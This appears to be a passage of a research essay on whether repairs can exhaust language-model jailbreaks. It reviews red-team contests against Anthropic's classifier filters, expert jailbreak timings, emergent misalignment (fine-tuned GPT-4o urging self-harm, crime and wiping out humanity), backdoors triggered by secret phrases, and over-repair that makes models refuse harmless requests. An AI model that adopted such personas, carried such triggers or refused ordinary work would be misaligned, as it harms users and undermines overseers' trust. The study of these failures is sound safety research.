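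*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar pattern in an unrelated network, which corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 per cent, but a newly trained attacker found a different weak point. Most of the new attacker's successes came from that point, though it may have succeeded much less often overall.

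Evidence from language models is less direct, because a new release changes much more than one repair does. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 resisted one category of harmful request better than Fable 5 did, but its overall rate was higher, partly because it refused fewer requests in general.

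KataGo is one program playing one game, and the other Go programs with the same weakness learned in much the same way. The defenders also made only a small effort. Retraining over the nine rounds took 1.3 per cent as much computation as training the original KataGo, and Wu never devoted more than a few tenths of a per cent of practice games to cyclic positions. The attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy and consult its network on every move. But a company that serves a chat assistant from its own computers can limit queries, notice repeated attacks and change the model while an attacker is still searching. This protection is incomplete, since Pelrine beat a bot he had no special access to.

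The KataGo case moderately supports the view that a trained model's failures do not run out when developers retrain it against one attack after another. The support would be strong if the resources attackers needed had stayed flat at high search, where the repairs seem to have made KataGo harder to beat, or if the defenders had put as many resources into finding attacks as into building KataGo.

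## Constitutional Classifiers: a filter outside the model and the hours needed to break it

KataGo's defenders changed the network itself, but attackers could still find ways to beat every version. The developer of a chat assistant can instead leave the network as it is and put a separate filter around it. Anthropic published a detailed test of this approach in January 2025 and reported the result in hours of attack, because nobody could count the flaws.

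### Why researchers count hours

Researchers have no agreed rule for when two prompts are the same jailbreak, so instead of counting jailbreaks they measure the hours of work or the number of queries needed to find one. For this they need to define only what counts as success. As with KataGo, finding a jailbreak would take more effort if jailbreaks were running out, although a better-designed defence also increases the effort.

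A search that finds no jailbreaks still helps estimate how rare they are. Suppose people find working jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour. The chance that T hours of searching produce none is exp(−r·T), which falls to 5 per cent when r·T is about 3. After 3,000 hours without success, r is therefore probably below one per 1,000 hours. This estimate applies only to people with the same skills and tools as those who searched.

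Published figures also mix the total time everyone spent per jailbreak found with the time the successful person spent. The total can be more than fifty times larger, because most people who search find nothing.

### Two filters and a list of rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop people from using Anthropic's model Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks. A novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions in a row and can't tell which answers are wrong. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is 0.6 per cent if the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak removes this protection.

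The system has one filter for requests and another for answers. Each is a language model that Anthropic fine-tuned for that job. After every token, the answer filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. This lets users read the answer as the model writes it.

The training examples came from a list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The list names permitted kinds of content, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A model with no training in refusal wrote requests and answers for every kind of content on the list. The researchers then made more examples by translating and rephrasing these, and had a model invent attacks based on known jailbreaks. A developer can cover a new danger by adding it to the list and generating more examples.

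### Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak

Anthropic then paid outsiders to attack an early version, which is called red teaming. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system was built. They had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten. A language model graded the answers by checking for points that an unguarded model's answers usually contained, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

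Sharma and colleagues estimated that the participants worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They divided the usage logs into short intervals, counted those in which each person was active, and adjusted the total using a survey of how long people said they had worked. They warn that the estimate may be too high, since people may overstate their hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five when answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's. Four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than thirty on the easiest. Sharma and colleagues think the best reports mostly exploited the grading and did little to defeat the filters. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to an ordinary programming error that let some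 text through after the answer filter had flagged it.

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the contest aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because a method that answers some of the questions also reveals a gap. His objection matters for any claim about depletion, since the hours measure only how scarce universal jailbreaks are. Partial ones were evidently common, and one is enough for an attacker who lacks only one piece of information.

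The filters in this test were also too strict for real use, since they refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues then built a version with smaller filters and a longer list of permitted content. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to below 5. The paid red teamers had not attacked this version, so the evidence from their thousands of hours of work applies only to the earlier one, which was too strict to deploy.

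A public challenge followed, which The Decoder dates to 3–10 February 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges, and the system held for five days. Four people then got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, which no one had found in the paid contest.

### Four systems in a year

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a filter system built to the 2025 design with three newer systems. They counted *high-risk vulnerabilities*, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

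| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28 | 0.036% |
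| Probe, then a filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The newest system starts with a *linear probe*, a formula that multiplies the guarded model's internal signals by learned weights and adds up the results. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those signals. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger filter, and the two scores together decide whether to block.

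Attackers found vulnerabilities less than half as often in the three newer systems combined (8 in 993,000 queries) as in the 2025 design. The evidence for the newest system alone is weaker, because at the 2025 design's rate attackers would still find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 12 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between tests, and the filters protected different Claude models.

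The successful attackers' times are harder to interpret. Four jailbreaks got the 2025 design to answer all eight questions, and their finders reported spending an average of 27 hours. One jailbreak did the same to the next system after 100 hours. Nobody managed this against the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours of combined work, and the one high-risk vulnerability found in it took its finder 30 hours. The 1,736 hours are less than one person's working year, and 100 hours is two and a half weeks of full-time work. That much work is a serious obstacle for an amateur but a minor one for a government or a well-funded group.

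Contest participants found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions from the system with a low-compute filter followed by a stronger one. But experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for it, using considerable effort and automated tools. A low discovery rate among paid volunteers is therefore weak evidence about what specialists can do.

### A filter as a kind of patch

Retraining a filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The filter can make only two kinds of mistake, blocking something harmless or letting something harmful through, and a developer can measure both before deploying the new version. A filter is also much smaller than the model it protects, so a company could plausibly replace one within hours. In these ways, retraining a filter resembles repairing Heartbleed.

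But the failure remains in the model, and retraining changes the whole filter, so a new version could let through attacks that the old one caught.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a filter can learn from a single attack. They took one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different forbidden requests, and the researchers trained a filter on these and on harmless requests. The filter cut the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, averaged over three guarded models. For unseen variants, such as the same strategy in a different disguise, the rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

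Most of the benefit came from the imitations. The average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12 per cent when the filter trained only on the original examples and about 1.3 per cent when it trained with all the imitations. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-search patterns to catch the attacks, which worked well on the same kinds of attack but noticeably worse on the variants. Training on imitations corresponds to Damien Miller's advice to search a whole program for similar mistakes.

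Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, so the experiment did not test the new filter against attackers who had studied it and looked for a way around it. KataGo's repairs failed against attackers of that kind. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may design attacks to exploit it. Quick repair also requires somebody to notice the jailbreak, and it comes too late if a single answer is enough to cause serious harm.

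### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks the safeguards of leading models with the developers' cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. This took ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours, about forty times as long, for another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than most other kinds.

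The fortyfold rise in the time experts needed does not show that repairs removed 97.5 per cent of a finite pool of equally findable jailbreaks. AISI compared two different systems, not one system before and after repairs. The ten-minute attack was also already public, so the experts only had to look it up and apply it, whereas they had to invent a new one for the later system.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's team, called the time needed to jailbreak a model a "pretty rough metric". He gave the example of a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from half an hour to five hours. He attributed the gains in robustness to the companies' investment in defences, since more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In data from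 a public competition, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness. He said his team's attacks had become more sophisticated each time the defences improved, and he thought the problem was far from solved.

In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. When a computer does the searching, expert hours measure only part of the effort, so a fall in those hours would not mean that the system had become weaker. The automation corresponds to the factor k in Faghani's equation. To compare systems over time, researchers will also have to report queries and computation, as Tseng and colleagues did for KataGo.

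### Why some filters must leave gaps

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents a mathematical argument that filtered systems "can never be completely safe". The theorem behind the article, from *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), is narrower.

The proof assumes that a useful filter takes less computation to run than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, a company could use it in the model's place, and somebody would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe. The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which lets anyone seal a message quickly but lets nobody open it without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers believe that such puzzles exist but have not proved it.

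Ball and colleagues' main theorem is that for any varied source of harmless prompts, there is some model, and some source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. This is because only the model has enough time to solve the puzzle.

The word "must" therefore means only that no fast filter works for every possible model. A particular filter on a particular model may have no gap, or none that an attacker could find in a reasonable time. Ball and colleagues constructed the model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. Spring's argument about software has the same limit.

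Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have a history of becoming real. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million by using a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. They also prove a result about filters on answers that holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers. Ball and colleagues point out that an answer filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. Instructions for making a weapon are probably closer to that easy case.

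The newest Anthropic system also falls partly outside the theorem. Ball and colleagues assume that the filter has no access to the model's internals, whereas Anthropic's probe uses signals that the model produces while it does the heavy computation. This design fits their conclusion that filters outside the model are not enough. The theorem therefore gives good reason not to expect a perfect external filter, but very little evidence about whether finding a jailbreak will keep getting harder.

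### Updating everyone, and starting again

When a software company publishes a patch, its customers still have to install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which a patch for software on office computers could take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of the machines. The company that hosts a chat assistant can replace the filter for every user at the same time.

This changes Rescorla's calculation, in which the harm from disclosure came from machines that nobody had updated yet. For a hosted model, the damage after publication, C_pub, can be close to zero. If the chance of rediscovery by an attacker is 5.7 per cent, RAND's estimate for one year, reporting is worthwhile as long as C_pub is less than about 6 per cent of the damage from secret use. Reporting jailbreaks can therefore be worthwhile even if they are dense. C_pub is not exactly zero because attackers can adapt a published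 jailbreak or try it on other companies' models, as AISI's experts did in the case that took them only ten minutes.

None of this applies to models whose parameters anyone can download. AISI points out that users can switch off any extra filter, easily remove the model's trained refusals, and keep their copy whatever the developer does later. A flaw in such a copy remains exploitable for as long as somebody keeps the copy, which is worse than slow patching.

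Hosted models have a different problem because companies replace them often. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, which guarded three different Claude models. A new model may fail on requests that the old one refused, so companies may have to repeat repairs they made inside the old model. An external filter reduces this problem because a company can put the same filter in front of the new model, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that the filter matters more for robustness than the model behind it. Their probe can't be reused in the same way because it depends on the internal signals of one model. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack behind the same filter, because the model may understand text that the weaker filter cannot.

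Repeatedly attacking and repairing one filter, as researchers did with KataGo, would test depletion more directly. The published comparisons changed the filter's design each time, so they show that better filters are harder to break but don't show whether repeated repairs use up the remaining jailbreaks.

External filters weakly support the view that trained models' failures can run out. Repairing a filter is a more local change than retraining the model, and hosting delivers the repair to every user, which weakens two of the reasons for doubting that the software evidence carries over. The support is weak because it covers only a few heavily defended topics on hosted models, experts still found universal jailbreaks in every system that AISI had tested by the end of 2025, and the failures remain in the model behind the filter.

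## Emergent misalignment and PatchBench: what a repair does to the rest of a model

To remove the failures that remain behind a filter, a developer has to change the model itself. This is usually done by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Because fine-tuning updates the model as a whole, examples about one kind of request can also change its answers to others. These changes may remove failures that nobody has found, or they may cause new ones.

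### How one training step reaches other inputs

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, as the training of image classifiers does. After one step on an example a, the error on some other input b changes by approximately

ΔL(b) ≈ −η · ∇L(a)·∇L(b)

Here L is the error, ∇L lists its sensitivity to each parameter, and η is the step size. The dot means multiplying matching entries in the two lists and adding the results. If the same parameter changes reduce both errors, the product is positive and the error on b falls too. If the changes conflict, the error on b rises. The error on b stays the same only if the product is zero.

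Suppose a tiny model scores each request on two properties, how much it concerns poison and how much it reads like fiction. Poison has a weight of 1 and fiction a weight of −1, and the model refuses when the weighted total is above 0.6. A request for a poison recipe written as a bedtime story scores equally on both, so its total is 0 and the model answers it. The developer trains the model to refuse this one request. Training raises each weight in proportion to the request's score on that property, so both rise equally, say by 0.4, to 1.4 and −0.6.

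| Request | Poison | Fiction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison recipe as a bedtime story (the reported jailbreak) | 1 | 1 | 0 (answers) | 0.8 (refuses) |
| Poison recipe in a short poem (never reported) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 (answers) | 0.9 (refuses) |
| Which houseplants are poisonous to dogs? | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 (answers) | 0.7 (refuses) |
| Ordinary bedtime story | 0 | 1 | −1 (answers) | −0.6 (answers) |

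The update fixed the reported jailbreak and an unreported one, but the model now refuses a harmless question about pets. Repairing Heartbleed had no such side effect. A real model has billions of parameters, so developers can't work out the side effects by hand and have to measure them.

Sculley and colleagues at Google summarized this as "changing anything changes everything" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). They were writing about systems in which changing one input signal shifts the weight the model gives to all the others. The rule doesn't predict how large the other changes will be or whether they will be improvements.

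### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known case of harmful spillover comes from Betley and colleagues, who described it in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity.

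*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear in control models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. So neither fine-tuning itself nor faulty code alone was enough to cause it. Of the models that Betley and colleagues tried, GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed it most strongly.

Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it does not require training on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, slightly more so with the subtle ones, but not on the correct answers.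 When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a version fine-tuned on bad advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Wang and colleagues also caused misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, without showing it examples of them. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than thousands of written answers. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

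### How much it depends on the model

Later studies measured the effect in different ways, which makes their rates hard to compare. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of prompts from other fields, respectively. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a model with 14 billion parameters reached a misalignment rate of 40 per cent while 99 per cent of its answers remained coherent.

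Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to make such results comparable. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested the fine-tuned models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. For each model, they left out every item from the same field as its training data. For twelve of the datasets, they also fine-tuned controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

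If a share r of a model's answers shows some behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ does afterwards, the shift is (r′ − r)/(1 − r). A rise from 20 to 60 per cent gives 0.5, because the share has risen by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The table shows each model's average over the thirteen datasets. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in ability tests | Change in share of coherent answers |
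|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The range is very wide, and model size doesn't explain it. The two newest models changed least, but one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, may have changed little because less of it was trained. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to chosen parts of the network instead of adjusting all the parameters, and in Qwen3.8-27B the add-on reached the attention parts of only 16 of the 64 layers. Ministral-3-14B also became worse at ordinary tasks, so some of its score may reflect lost competence.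 Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so they could not measure the variation between training runs.

For anyone repairing a model, the most useful finding from Domingues and colleagues is that a short, fixed list of test questions can easily miss what retraining changed. Most studies reuse eight questions from Betley and colleagues. On those eight, the models that Domingues and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code scored 0.00 on average, although they had become noticeably more discriminatory, with a shift of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour.

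### Why narrow training has broad effects

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

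The most powerful of the ten, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in web text that quotes morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the others corresponded to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, including those characters' other behaviour.

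Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. By adjusting single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these stories did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The model may learn the character from the stories, but it seems to adopt it only when the training shows an assistant speaking that way.

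Other explanations remain possible. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the process in its subtitle as the erosion of safety alignment. Erosion can't fully explain it, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

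### Reversing it with 120 examples

Under the persona account, correction should spread as easily as harm, and Wang and colleagues found that it does. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each (140 in total, though they count 120), only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5 per cent misaligned after the same number of steps.

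This is the best evidence that a repair can fix failures nobody found. The health examples did not mention robbing banks or ruling the world, but the model stopped giving harmful answers about those subjects too. In Geer's terms, it doesn't matter how many such answers existed, because the training acted on their shared cause. Damien Miller recommended searching a whole program for every instance of a mistake, and training on 120 examples had a similar effect without a search.

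These rates overstate how complete the correction was. On a broader set of tests, every misaligned behaviour became rarer, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data from another field may mainly suppress the spread of the problem, whereas training on data from the original field undoes more of its cause.

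A second weakness is that a repair can hide misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and others in which some common remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the conversation contained a particular kind of cue. Wang and colleagues found that a problem can also exist before tests detect it. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when bad examples made up 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data.

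Harmless training data is not always safe either. GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on ordinary answers written by people. An internal version without safety training sometimes recommended suicide unprompted, and training on harmless human-written data made it do so more often.

Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "this specific type of emergent misalignment". They had caused the misalignment themselves, with one short burst of training on a model that behaved well beforehand, so the corrective examples only had to restore its earlier behaviour. A jailbreak that works on a new model is different, because the model may never have refused that kind of request.

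### PatchBench: 400 failures and their neighbours

To find out how far ordinary jailbreak repairs spread, researchers need real failures and a systematic way to examine a model's behavior around them. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and cut them by hand to 15,314. They gave these prompts to eight open models from four companies and got 122,512 answers. WildGuard, a model that classifies requests and answers, marked 6,380 of the answers as harmful and responsive. For each of the eight models, they then used a language model to compare pairs of answers and rank them by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 by hand and kept 50.

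The result is 400 verified failures, each a prompt paired with the harmful answer one model gave. Weapons account for 38.5 per cent, cyberattacks for 36 per cent, and other crime, fraud and abuse for the rest. Of the 309 different prompts, 241 appear for only one model. This suggests that models mostly fail on different prompts, although keeping only the worst 50 failures per model would reduce the overlap even if the models shared many milder ones.

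For each failure, Canesse and colleagues had a language model write 29 more prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants of the original: ten paraphrases, two translations, three with changed punctuation, three with changed spelling or grammar, and one with upper and lower case swapped. Five are harmless prompts with the same structure as the original, and five are harmless prompts that reuse its alarming words. If the original asks how to silence a pistol with household materials, a harmless prompt with the same structure might ask how to quieten a washing machine with household materials, and one with the same words might ask why some countries restrict silencers.

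PatchBench reports two scores. The *harmful neighbour correction score* is the share of the original prompt and its 19 harmful variants that the model refuses. The *benign neighbour preservation score* is the share of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse. A perfect repair would score 100 on both.

Canesse and colleagues applied these scores to four methods of *activation steering*, which pushes a model towards refusal by adding to its internal signals while it runs, leaving its parameters unchanged. Steering takes less computation than training and can in principle be more precise. The simplest method, AST, adds the same push to every request. CAST adds it only when the signals resemble those that harmful requests produce. AdaSteer varies the strength of the push with each request and adds a second push against refusal on harmless ones. AlphaSteer uses a learned formula designed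 to give almost no push when the signals resemble those of ordinary requests.

The next table shows averages over four small models with three to eight billion parameters. The last column gives the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that developers often use to check a model's general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful neighbours refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
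|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |
| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |

Even before any repair, the models refused about 30 per cent of the harmful neighbours of jailbreaks they had answered. Small changes of wording often made a model refuse, so the failure region around a jailbreak is patchy.

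Only CAST left general knowledge nearly untouched, and MMLU was most misleading for this method. On Llama 3.1 8B, the MMLU score fell by 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered fell from 97.1 to 70.8 per cent. On Gemma 3 4B, the score fell by 0.52 points and the share answered fell from 98.8 to 76.8 per cent. MMLU contains few questions that look like jailbreaks, so it can't show damage close to the repair. AST damaged both general knowledge and the answering of harmless neighbours, losing up to 21.6 points on MMLU.

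### Over-repair and under-repair

Repairs can go wrong in two ways. In *over-repair*, the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble the reported prompt. In *under-repair*, it refuses the reported prompt but still answers close variants.

On average, AlphaSteer made the model refuse about ten more of the 20 harmful prompts around each failure and about one more of the ten harmless ones. AST made it refuse about 12 more harmful prompts, but also nearly five more harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless prompts refused under AlphaSteer mostly had the same structure as the original prompt, while on Gemma 3 4B, CAST's refusals of harmless prompts were more often triggered by alarming words.

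Unnecessary refusals do not help an attacker, so over-repair does not create new jailbreaks, but it does limit how many repairs a developer can make. Suppose that each repair made a model refuse a further 1 per cent of the harmless requests it still answered. After 50 repairs it would refuse about 40 per cent of all harmless requests, and the developer would have had to stop long before then, however many jailbreaks remained. Anthropic had to loosen its first filters for the same reason. Canesse and colleagues call the accumulation of such refusals over many repairs an open problem. They did not measure it, because they gave each model one general patch, fitted to hundreds of prompts, and then examined it at 50 places.

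Under-repair was also common. After CAST, Gemma 3 4B still failed to refuse about two in five harmful prompts. AST, the method that produced the most refusals, missed about one in ten on average. Nobody designed these variants to defeat the patch, so an attacker who studied it would presumably get past it more often.

The results hold up reasonably well under the checks that Canesse and colleagues made. WildGuard agreed with human judges on 92.6 per cent of a sample. It missed refusals more often than it flagged false ones, so the real loss of harmless answers is probably slightly larger than measured. The average ranking of the methods stayed the same on a second set of neighbours written by a different language model. The ranking changed on a larger model, Llama-4-Scout, where AST preserved 94.5 per cent of the harmless answers and AlphaSteer only 74.8. A trade-off appeared on every model,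 but a developer can't assume that the method with the best record elsewhere will be the most precise on a new one.

Fine-tuning can also under-repair a model. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patcher* that earlier methods often overfit a reported failure, removing the symptom but not the cause. They study *backdoors*, in which an attacker poisons the training data so that a secret phrase switches off the model's refusals. Starting from a single reported failure, they measure how strongly each word of the prompt affects the probability of the harmful answer, and treat the most influential words as the secret phrase. They then insert those words into many other harmful requests and train the model to refuse them all.

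To limit a repair's side effects, Gao and colleagues penalize any change in the model's answers to a set of harmless prompts. They report that their method removes backdoors and preserves ordinary ability. But a backdoor is unusually similar to a software bug, because one identifiable cause, the planted phrase, produces all the failures. Ordinary jailbreaks may have no such phrase.

### Patches that a customer can install

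Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) have tried to distribute small patches for language models, as software companies do for programs. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, they leave the model unchanged and put a learned prefix in front of every input. The prefix is as long as 50 tokens but consists of numbers adjusted in training, not readable words. For Llama 2 7B, it adds 0.003 per cent to the number of parameters and takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the model.

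Training the prefix takes two stages. In the first, the model with its prefix learns to imitate the answers of a safer model. In the second, it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the safer model and one from the unpatched model, and learns to prefer the safer model's answer. Because the safer model only has to supply answers, it can come from another company.

Patches that target a single problem look very effective. One toxicity patch for Llama 2 7B was tested on prompts that tend to provoke abusive text, with 25 attempts at each prompt. The share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 99.2 per cent to 12.5 per cent. Another patch cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 70 per cent to zero on three models. Toxicity patches changed the MMLU scores of two Llama models by less than a point, but Aya-23 8B lost more than five points.

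Arif and colleagues did not check whether the patch against harmful requests also made the models refuse harmless ones, which is the kind of side effect PatchBench tests for. A model that refused everything would have passed with the same perfect score. The fluency scores suggest something like this. For all three models, the patched version and the safer model it imitated have identical scores to four decimal places, which would happen if both gave the same stock refusal to every request in the test.

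The patch against gender bias shows how an over-repaired model can score well on a narrow measure. Arif and colleagues print the patched model's continuations of two sentences, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting things. Both times the model wrote the same text about a sociable person who enjoys travelling. The text scores well for bias because it contains no gendered words, but the model ignored the sentence it was supposed to continue.

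Nor do the patches combine as software patches usually do. Arif and colleagues conclude that joining separate patches end to end protects against several problems, but their own experiments on Llama 2 7B give little support for this. With only the toxicity patch, the toxic rate was 43 per cent on the set of prompts used for this comparison. They then added a patch against gender bias in several ways:

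| How the second repair was added | Toxic rate |
|---|---|
| No patches at all | 100% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% |
| Average of the two separate patches | 100% |
| Second patch trained on top of the first, then both used together | 83% |
| Same patch trained further on the second problem | 58% |

Each new patch succeeded at its own task but undid much of the first one. Further training on the same patch preserved the most of the first repair, and mixing in examples of the first problem made no difference to the toxic rate. A third repair, against harmful requests, produced 94 to 100 per cent safe answers, but the toxic rate afterwards was 85 per cent with further training and 93 per cent with stacked patches.

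This is limited evidence about large-scale retraining, because fifty tokens have little room for several repairs and a developer who fine-tunes the whole model has far more. KataGo's defenders kept most of their earlier gains by continuing to train against old attackers.

### Which spillover matters more

For a single repair, helpful spillover seems to matter more than harmful spillover. Most of the steering methods stopped many more harmful answers than harmless ones, and a jailbreak is a security hole, which is worse than an unnecessary refusal. In GPT-4o, the effects of corrective fine-tuning spread even further, to subjects that the examples didn't cover.

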